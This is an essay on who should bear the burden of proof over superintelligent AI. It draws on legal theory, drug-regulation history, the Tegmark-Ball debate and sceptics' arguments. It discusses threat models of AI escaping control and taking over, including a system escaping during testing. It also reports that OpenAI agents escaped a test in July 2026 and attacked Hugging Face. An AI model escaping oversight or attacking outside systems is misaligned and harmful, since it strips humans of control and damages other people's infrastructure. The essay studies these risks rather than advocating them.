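# The burden of proof over superintelligent AI, and the analogy with less intelligent species

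## What is in dispute, and three meanings of "burden of proof"

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) think that a system much more capable than humans could end up with aims that conflict with human survival, and that humans could not then stop it. In the worst case, everyone would die. Others think this is very unlikely, or that the argument for it is too speculative to act on. Neither side can settle the matter by examining such a system, because none exists yet. Much of the dispute is therefore about who must prove what, and whether the burden falls on the companies that build AI, the people who warn about it, or neither.

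A *superintelligence* is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and research. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. *Weaker systems* are AI systems that humans could stop if the systems turned against them, and *stronger systems* are ones that humans could not. Whether a system is weaker or stronger depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. A laboratory might be able to switch off a highly capable system on its own guarded computers, but not a less capable one whose copies had spread across the internet. Those who warn of catastrophe expect a superintelligence to be a stronger system, which some sceptics dispute.

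The catastrophe claim holds only if all of its parts are true. A superintelligence with hostile aims would be a dangerous product, but perhaps nothing worse, if people could switch it off. One that nobody could stop would be alarming but not fatal if its aims allowed people to survive. A sceptic can therefore doubt that the system would have bad aims, that people would be unable to stop it, or that anyone will build it soon, and two sceptics who doubt the claim for different reasons may agree on very little else.

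Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the dispute between the two camps. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast and to sort each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. They counted 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about the risk of human extinction or something comparable. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow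 sample, and the reasons guests give on air may not be their real ones. But if the finding is roughly right, the two sides are arguing about the future behaviour of something that doesn't exist yet, which would help explain why each would like the other to carry the burden of proof.

### A duty, a starting belief and a rule

The phrase "burden of proof" has at least three meanings. Suppose a town has a new road bridge, finished but still closed to traffic. At a public meeting, a resident says that it will fall in the first big flood, and the builder asks her why. She should then give a reason or withdraw the claim. This is a *debating duty*, which Bodlović (2020) describes as a person's obligation to support a position once an opponent challenges it. If she answers that the piers stand on silt, the builder should reply, perhaps with a drawing that shows the piles reaching rock. The duty passes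 back and forth, and it would have begun with the builder if he had opened the meeting by saying that the bridge was safe.

The duty to defend a claim need not fall equally on both sides of a debate. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) point out that someone who says dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to produce evidence, while someone who denies it does. This is for the sake of efficiency, since people would never get through an argument if they had to defend everything they all already had good grounds to accept.

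Suppose someone missed the meeting and has heard nothing about silt. If a friend asks her whether the bridge will hold, she should say yes, because nearly all new road bridges do. This is a *presumption* in the sense of a starting belief, which she keeps until evidence changes it. A crack in the deck after the first frost should make her much less confident. She needs grounds for her belief, but she doesn't have to argue for it to anyone.

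People also use "presumption" for something that has little to do with likelihood. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, insisted that a presumption means a position stands until someone brings sufficient reason against it, not that it has "a preponderance of probability" in its favour. The presumption of innocence works this way. A juror who respects it isn't estimating what share of defendants are innocent. Aijaz and colleagues think a belief about superintelligence can't have the same protected status, at least where people only want to find out what is true. There, they say, each side needs evidence for its view, and they credit the philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury with the same conclusion. So anyone who says "the presumption must be that it would kill us", or "the presumption must be that it would be fine", has made a claim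 about likelihood and needs evidence for it.

The town's inspector has a different job, which is to keep the bridge closed until the builder has run a load test and she is satisfied with the result. She is following a *permission rule*, which sets who must show what before somebody may act. She may think it 95 per cent likely that the bridge will hold and still refuse to open it, because a one-in-twenty chance of dropping a bus into the river is far too high. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when an action would be extremely risky if some claim were false, people considering it should usually demand stronger evidence for the claim than against it. They cover both believing and acting with the term "attitudinal" burden, meaning the evidence a person must have before doing either. For AI it helps to separate the two, because higher stakes can increase the evidence needed to act without changing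 how likely the claim is to be true.

In *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, Wexler and Effron (1984) give an example of a permission rule: a driver reaches a junction where the traffic light shows red and green together. The conflicting signals prove nothing, but she still knows she has to stop. This is why they call burden of proof "a technique for making decisions in the absence of proof". They add that every burden on one side benefits the other, and that where to put it is a policy choice.

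Their history of nuisance law (the law on harm that spreads from a neighbour's land) supports this. In a 1629 case, smoke from a coal-burning brewery had driven a man from his home. He had to prove only the harm and the brewer's act, and the brewer could not escape liability by arguing that the town needed breweries. From the middle of the eighteenth century, judges made the neighbour's task steadily harder, although smoke was no less harmful than before. On Wexler and Effron's account, the judges did this because they had come to regard economic development as essential.

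Wexler and Effron also observe that the law tends to put hurdles in front of whoever wants to change the status quo. This gives no clear answer for AI, because a company that trains a far more capable system is about to change the world, while a campaigner who wants a ban is asking to change the law. Each can claim that the other is trying to change the status quo.

### Producing evidence, persuading, and how much is enough

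Lawyers split the burden of proof in two, and the distinction is useful outside the courtroom. NY Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a short answer from a court law librarian, separates the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. A party meets the first by offering enough evidence for a reasonable judge or jury to find in its favour, and the second by actually convincing them. At the bridge, the inspector might refuse to reopen her file over a vague complaint and ask the resident for at least a soil survey. Once she has the survey, the builder has to convince her that the piers will stand.

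So the two burdens can rest on different people. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) describes a murder trial in which the defendant must produce some evidence that she acted in self-defence, after which the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not. A similar division is possible for AI, though people who argue as though one side must carry both burdens tend to miss it. One could ask those who warn of catastrophe for enough evidence to make the danger a serious question, and then ask the developers for a convincing answer.

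Calegari and Sartor describe two cases in which the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In one, a woman has shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. In the other, a patient has come to harm, and it is unclear whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. The contested point is undecided in both cases, but the woman goes free because the prosecution had to rule out self-defence, while the doctor is liable because, under the rule they assume for the example, she had to show that she was not negligent. Their formal model first labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided without regard to burdens, then resolves the undecided arguments against the side with the burden of persuasion. Because so much about superintelligence is undecided, this second step could determine the result of a dispute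 about it.

In the same model, doubt about an early step of an argument counts against the party who has to persuade. If the case against self-defence rests on a witness of doubtful reliability, the prosecution fails, even if the rest of its case is coherent. This is a difficulty for both camps, because the case for catastrophe has several steps, and so does any case that a new system will stay under control.

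The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be, and a burden of proof is incomplete without one. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) lists four legal standards, from lowest to highest: a scintilla, or trace, of evidence; a preponderance of evidence (more convincing than what the other side offers, the usual test in civil cases); clear and convincing evidence; and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It notes that lawyers still argue over the exact definitions. A preponderance of evidence would be far too low a standard for opening the bridge, but perhaps higher than necessary for closing it for a day to look at a crack.

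All this is easy to miss because "prove" suggests certainty in ordinary speech. According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. That may well be true, but towns open bridges without a guarantee that they will be safe for ever. His conclusion is a reason not to build superintelligence only if a guarantee is the right standard. That needs a further argument, perhaps from his other premise that extinction allows no second attempt.

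### How the disputants talk past each other

On a panel, a campaigner might tell an engineer from an AI company that the company should stop because "you cannot prove it is safe", and the engineer might reply, "You cannot prove it is dangerous." Both remarks may be true, but they don't answer each other because the speakers mean different burdens of proof. The campaigner has in mind a permission rule, under which the company may not proceed until it has shown that its AI is safe. The engineer has in mind the debating duty, under which the campaigner owes reasons for predicting a disaster.

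He then argues that humans are cleverer than gorillas, and that gorillas now depend on human goodwill. She replies that her company's models nearly always do what people ask, and that when one misbehaves somebody switches it off. Both are now briefly discussing what to expect of a superintelligence before anyone has built one. Then he says that good behaviour so far is no guarantee, which returns him to the permission rule, now with the highest possible standard of proof. She says that we can learn nothing about software from gorillas, and assumes that having answered his objection, she is free to build.

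The bridge example makes both mistakes easy to see. A resident who can't explain why the bridge will fall has lost the argument, but the bridge still stays closed until the load test. A builder who hasn't yet run the test isn't allowed to open the bridge, but this doesn't show that it will fall.

Walton and Macagno report Gaskins's complaint that a common style of argument in public life now amounts to "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". They also report Allen's reply that such reasoning is legitimate in court, where somebody has to decide under uncertainty and everyone knows the standards in advance. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), a law-journal article, takes up Gaskins's idea that a legal burden of proof compensates for uncertainty. Together, these writers suggest that the panel lacks an agreed rule, an agreed standard, and somebody whose decision both the campaigner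 and the engineer accept.

The last of these may be the most serious. Walton and Macagno borrow an example from the evidence scholar Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B opposes it. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money and A loses, so the burden, which Wigmore calls the "risk of nonpersuasion", is on A. The example works because M, who makes the decision, is a separate person from A. Where no law requires outside approval, a company that wants to train a more capable system is both A and M, so it can proceed even if its critics remain unpersuaded.

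### How the arguments fit together

Two arguments bear mainly on the starting belief. Supporters of the *species analogy* argue that superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to less intelligent animals, and that we should therefore presume danger. Their opponents would drop that presumption because people have widely used weaker systems and have been able to correct them. It is as if the builder had used a material that nobody had tried at such a span, so that "Nearly all new road bridges hold" was no longer a safe place to start. One engineer might point to small test spans that had all held, and another to structures that failed when somebody scaled them up. With AI, people can safely collect a record only from systems they could stop, so the record can't include the kind of system that worries people.

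Even if either argument succeeded completely, it would not settle what the permission rule should be. A council can keep a bridge closed although it expects the bridge to hold, or open one it doubts will hold because the only other crossing is worse.

People have taken three broad views of where the burden should lie. On the *developer-burden view*, those who build very capable AI must first show that it is safe enough. On the *claimant-burden view*, those who predict catastrophe must first show that the danger is real. On the *weighing view*, neither side starts with a burden, and people should compare probabilities, harms and benefits. These views address somewhat different questions. The developer-burden view is mostly about permission, while the claimant-burden view starts from the duties of debate, though its supporters often also want a conclusion about permission.

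The question has become practical in late 2026. In September, OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules, including evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). The same month it paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it has since cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and says the delay is unrelated to any safety incident (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, in Greek). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before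 crossing each threshold of capability. It left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

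## The view that developers must show their systems are safe

Supporters of the developer-burden view agree that a company should have to convince somebody else that a superintelligence is safe before building it, but they disagree about how strong the evidence must be. No company could ever build one under the strictest version, while a looser version would treat it much like a new medicine.

### How much evidence supporters ask for

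In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) writes that AI developers, like those of any other product or service, must show that their system will be safe, regardless of its abilities, what it later learns or how long people use it. He concedes that this is a very high standard. Nobody could show that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, he says, and it would be harder still to show this for a far more capable agent. He thinks the most anyone could show is that the chance of safe behaviour is above zero.

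If no developer can meet the burden of proof, the requirement amounts to a ban, and by September 2026 he wanted a ban. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause would not be enough and that people should never build a general superintelligence, though they could go on building narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. He explained there that his 99 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction is another way of saying that control is impossible. Anyone who doubts his arguments for impossibility therefore has no separate reason to accept the estimate.

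Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, sets a standard closer to the one that regulators use. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from late 2025 with a former White House adviser on AI policy, Tegmark calls for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. A company would measure the harms and benefits of its system and submit the figures to independent experts with no financial stake, who would approve the system if the benefits outweighed the harms. He also cites nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Tegmark (2023) had asked for more in *Provably Safe AI*. He wanted proof that harm was impossible under the laws of physics, because merely trying to prevent it would not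 be enough against a superintelligent adversary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they are not asking for proof that AI is safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they explain how a proof about a memory chip can fail. An engineer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program can't alter a certain memory cell. But an attacker can still alter it by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically, because real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the proof. A proof that an AI will behave well could fail in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they approve of justified risks, but they compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to a small danger that nobody can rule out.

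Anyone who claims that superintelligent AI leads to disaster by default should be able to support the claim, just as someone who says a car is heading for a cliff should be able to point to the cliff. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disaster is the default, developers cannot show their systems are safe under any standard of proof, even a preponderance of the evidence. If they are wrong, their argument gives little support to placing a special burden on developers, which would need some other justification.

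### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, turned this view into a public demand on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". This would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 70,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

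The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The wording allows both readings, since a prohibition with conditions for lifting it works as a permission rule unless nobody can meet the conditions, in which case it is a ban.

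The conditions are also rather loose. It is unclear who would decide whether either has been met, or what evidence should persuade scientists to reach a consensus. Public buy-in isn't evidence of safety, so a company could have an excellent safety record and still fail to get it. The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin, writing for the same institute, has "most". A system that was unbeatable at mathematics, law and programming but poor at running a business might be superintelligent under Hardin's wording but not the Statement's.

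### Why put the burden on developers?

Tegmark's main argument is that nobody can learn from an extinction. For most of history, people made safety rules only after an invention had hurt someone, as with fire codes and seat belts. He thinks this was a good strategy because most people survived the early accidents and could correct the mistakes. But nobody proposes selling hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulating them after the first nuclear winter. He thinks superintelligence also needs rules before the first accident, and that it would be worse than hydrogen bombs because even a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors.

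This is a good reason to want evidence in advance. It doesn't show how likely the disaster is, and it applies only to a system whose first serious failure would also be the last. Yampolskiy goes further than Tegmark. He told The Great Simplification that laboratories used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a superintelligence might escape during the test. If so, requiring evidence before release is too late, and the company must make its case before it has a system to examine. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an AI project present a *safety case* before it crosses each of a list of thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper concedes that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before anyone has trained the model.

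If someone must produce evidence in advance, the reason for choosing the developer is mostly practical. The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who built it, while an outside critic may have only the public version. Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, therefore argues that the burden should be on companies to prove their models safe, not on auditors to prove them dangerous.

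Requiring developers to show that their systems are safe also gives them a reason to look for dangers. A company that may proceed until someone finds a danger is better off not looking for one. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers of the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that needs permission can't gain by avoiding investigation and disclosure, though it will still be tempted to run only the tests it expects to pass. Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. This is why Tegmark would have the company produce the evidence and somebody else judge it. Wigmore's example of the property owner and the investor depended on the same separation.

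A third argument is about consent. A company that takes a one-in-a-hundred chance with everyone's life makes that decision for them, unlike a mountaineer who accepts the same risk for herself. Hardin quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Businesses that harm strangers often have to compensate them, and an essay in Noema argues that companies take more risks when they don't bear the consequences. But when Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, said that a company that released a dangerous system would be liable for the harm, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability doesn't help in that case.

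Consent is hard to apply as a standard because nobody can get the agreement of eight billion people. In practice it means a vote or a poll. The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026, 69 per cent wanted some form of conditional prohibition. Both majorities are substantial, but campaigners published both polls. Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence is weaker than it sounds, because it appears to rest on the finding that only 5 per cent support the current unregulated development. Delay would also affect people who haven't consented to it, such as those with diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

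Supporters of this view also appeal to precedent. Tegmark points out that makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors must all satisfy a regulator first, and says that the United States has more rules for sandwiches than for superintelligence. But AI systems are software, and software has mostly escaped such duties. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that developers offer software as is and disclaim liability in contracts that consumers have to sign, although courts long ago rejected similar disclaimers for physical goods. In his 2021 paper, Yampolskiy says that the makers of any product carry the burden of proof, but he also complains about these contracts. Whether the precedent applies therefore depends on whether a superintelligence is more like a reactor or ordinary software. That is largely a question of how dangerous it is, which the two sides already dispute.

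### How the burden moved in drug law

Supporters most often cite medicines, for which the burden in the United States shifted in stages. The FDA's account of the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 describes a burden that fell largely on the government. A manufacturer could sell a drug without submitting anything first, and the government could take it off the market only by showing that its label was false and misleading. Vaccines and other biological products were already an exception. *History of Federal Regulation* recounts that Congress required federal approval before their sale in 1902, a year after contaminated smallpox vaccines and diphtheria antitoxins caused tetanus outbreaks and killed several children.

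In 1937, a manufacturer sold sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for strep throat, as a liquid that contained a poison also used in antifreeze. The manufacturer had no legal duty to test the mixture for safety. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, but an FDA overview gives a total of 107 and says most were children. After these deaths, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, the act required manufacturers to provide scientific proof that a new drug was safe before they could market it. The law still allowed new drugs onto the market, and PharmTech reports that the FDA received more than 1,200 applications in the first year.

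The next disaster was thalidomide, a drug that damaged unborn children. Tegmark uses it in the debate to show what happens without proper trials, but he gets the history wrong when he says it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects at more than 10,000 worldwide, and the drug never reached the American market in those years. According to Global Health NOW, FDA official Frances Kelsey distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more until the birth defects became clear and the company withdrew its application.

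The true story of thalidomide supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does. He argues that a regulator should ask for evidence about all of a product's side effects, since a list of forbidden harms would cover only the ones that people had already thought of. Congress wrote the 1938 rule because of a poisonous solvent, but Kelsey used it to refuse a drug that harmed people in an entirely different way. The story also complicates his argument, because about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial. The burden of proof applied to sale, so it did not stop the drug from reaching people during testing, which is when Yampolskiy fears that a superintelligence would escape.

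Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to give substantial evidence that a drug worked, on top of the existing requirement to show that it was safe, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the law couldn't account for the whole fall. Peltzman's estimate concerns the duty to show that a drug works, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the 1938 duty to show that a drug is safe, which is the closer parallel to the developer-burden view.

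The parallel fails at an important point, because Congress moved the burden after people had died and had learned from those deaths roughly what to require. Opponents of an early burden on AI can argue that sensible rules come about this way, while supporters can reply that superintelligence might leave no survivors to write them. A serious accident with a weaker system could perhaps prompt and inform such rules, as the sulfanilamide deaths did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he would have expected something like this to scare people out of building anything more capable. He did see some encouraging signs, including company leaders who said they might be open to a pause.

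### Objections and replies

Ball's first objection to an FDA for AI is that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation regulator asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbines' chemistry meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that a company could also state how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails. PC Gamer reports that he similarly wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

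This answers the logical objection, since evidence can show that a failure rate is low. But engineers estimate the failure rate of turbines by running many of them and learning how they break. Yampolskiy gives an example of why this is harder for AI. Somebody testing a program that books flights can check that it never picks a departure later than the day the traveller has to arrive. There is no such list of checks for a system that invents new physics. Ball asked what a company could affirm about the safety of something so general, and Tegmark holds that working this out is the company's job. Until a company succeeds, the rule would in practice be a ban. Supporters who think that control is very hard may be happy with that, but they shouldn't then say that the rule treats AI like any new medicine.

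A strict rule might also have blocked useful inventions. Ball thinks good standards come from years of use, and that officials who write them without experience produce unrealistic ones. He criticises the FDA on these grounds. He says its trials look for an average effect across a large population, which suits a disease that is much the same in everyone, but many cancers may need treatment designed for one patient. He adds that the people who run the trials now have an interest in keeping them. He also imagines a future AI model that solves long-standing problems in mathematics and reasons about law better than any human, but threatens nobody. He expects a ban on superintelligence to cover it.

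Tegmark replies that the burden of proof should apply only to systems that could cause a catastrophe. He is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and about self-driving cars, which he believes could save over a million lives a year. He would rather have a safe superintelligence in 20 years than an unsafe one in three. His position is reasonable if a regulator can tell the useful tools from the dangerous systems. Yampolskiy also wants to keep the tools, but he wrote in 2021 that the boundary between a tool and a general AI is very fuzzy and will probably shift as tools gain abilities. Companies will have a strong incentive to describe general systems as tools, and a regulator that distrusts those descriptions will sometimes delay a genuine tool.

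Ball also doubts that anyone can establish safety by theory alone. Researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence and study them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as a global government cartel. Ball's worst fear is tyranny by the few people who control such systems, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely. An established AI company might also welcome an approval process because it can afford the paperwork and a new rival can't. Businesses and workers outside the industry could use the process to their advantage too. Ball describes a panel with union representatives that votes against a beneficial model because it might eliminate jobs.

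Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and would be content to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the US government. Ball made a remark that helps Tegmark's case. He said that if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would still oppose the law but wouldn't worry about the outcome. A narrow question gives interested parties less room to influence the answer, but it doesn't make the evidence any cheaper to produce, and it wouldn't reassure someone who fears the approved group itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which rebroadcast the debate, the host says he signed the Statement but doesn't love the idea of an FDA-like regulator, and might "hold my nose" and accept one if nothing better were available.

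A company or country that accepts the burden of proof alone may fall behind. According to Yampolskiy, the leading laboratories believe that if one company stops, it will be replaced, the others will continue, and nobody will be safer. He thinks this reasoning makes sense in theory, and he wants the United States and China to press all the laboratories to stop together. Ball thinks his country would lose a great deal by slowing itself down while others did not.

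Tegmark answers that there are two races. Countries are competing for economic and military dominance, which they can win with tools they control. Some companies are also in what he calls a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects China to stay out of the second race, because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. Some of his evidence is second-hand. He says Elon Musk told him that senior Chinese officials looked unhappy when Musk gave them this warning in 2023, and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The Cognitive Revolution's host adds that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory, signed the Statement, but admits that a ban in one country alone carries real competitive risks.

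Tegmark's answer works for a government that already believes whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. A government that thinks its rival might keep control still has reason to fear losing the race. It will probably want its rival held to the same burden of proof, and a way to verify this, before it accepts the burden itself.

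## The view that those who predict catastrophe must show the danger

People who place the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe would leave developers free to build until somebody shows that the danger is real. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the fear of extinction unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" On the podcast EconTalk the same year, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged Yudkowsky and others to produce a mathematical model of the risk, as *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records.

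Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called this figure "not grounded on science" and said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published the same month, calls for more discipline in the debate.

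Andreessen suspects that people who earn a living by warning about AI have an interest in the panic. He and Huang earn part of their living from AI, so financial interest doesn't favour either side. Some of their arguments are much better than others, so they are worth considering separately.

### Whoever makes a claim must support it

People who warn of catastrophe have a duty in debate to give reasons, and critics think the reasons given so far are poor. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer "a daisy chain of thought experiments" in their book instead of evidence.

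But most sceptics also make claims of their own. Andreessen writes near the start of his essay that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He argues that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still beats people who are trying to win. Owning code also doesn't guarantee control over it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had an owner.

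The premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted show that both sides make substantial claims. LeCun's view that the danger is manageable depends partly on his forecast that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He expects the assistant to block such attempts as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy's view depends on the claim that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more. If anyone who makes a claim must prove it, both LeCun and Yampolskiy must provide evidence for theirs.

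The optimists in the study were also mostly making claims of their own about extinction. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, and the models classified 82 per cent of the pairs on extinction as incompatible, compared with 37 per cent on AI's effect on jobs. Across all topics, pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion (5.85 on average, against 5.47 for optimists). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, they were already acting as though they had the burden of proof.

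### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Cowen, a more careful sceptic, makes no forecast. He wrote in a blog post that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would change, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He thinks long arguments about the subject make people gloomier than they should be, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated world keeps working. He calls extinction "a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concludes, "We should take the plunge."

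The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The *safe uncertainty fallacy* is the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium for their reactor, and give extinction a one-in-a-hundred chance, but that estimate would fall whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for the visit. Alexander also argues that a lack of proof does not make the chance zero. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

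Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe, but it doesn't make anything dangerous either, and his reply is weaker on that point. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. But "superintelligence will kill everyone", "superintelligence will rule over us for ever" and "superintelligence will leave us alone" can't each have a 50 per cent chance, because at most one of them can be true. He had made the same objection to counting the aliens' motives, where the answer depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. He accepts that any number other than 50 per cent needs a specific argument, but for his own estimate of 33 per cent he says only that he has thought about the question a lot, which a sceptic can't check.

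Alexander also leaves part of Cowen's case unrefuted. By "We should take the plunge," Cowen may mean a general rule of allowing inventions whose effects nobody can foresee, on the grounds that societies do better overall when they let people try them. Alexander responds with a joke, that modern America excels at strangling innovation and has at last found a problem that calls for it. Tegmark gives a more serious answer, that nobody can learn from an extinction.

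Cowen's request for a mathematical model is reasonable insofar as a model would make people state their assumptions. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) relays one attempt by the writer Rohit Krishnan. He borrowed the form of the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a series of factors. Suppose such a model has six steps, all of which must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is under 2 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 53 per cent. The disagreement is over the probabilities given to the steps, which are guesses.

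Cowen's two positions are also hard to reconcile. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can build a model that should satisfy him, so his burden of proof is impossible to meet. His standard would then amount to permission to build anything, just as Yampolskiy's standard for developers amounted to a ban because they could not meet it.

### Warnings that nothing could refute

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, develop Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis and direct it at Yudkowsky and Soares. They write for the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about existing AIs, because otherwise nobody can test it in time. They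 compare the theory's supporters to someone who sees a colleague bring home-made cookies to the office and suspects a plot to poison everyone. People share cookies for many reasons, and nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

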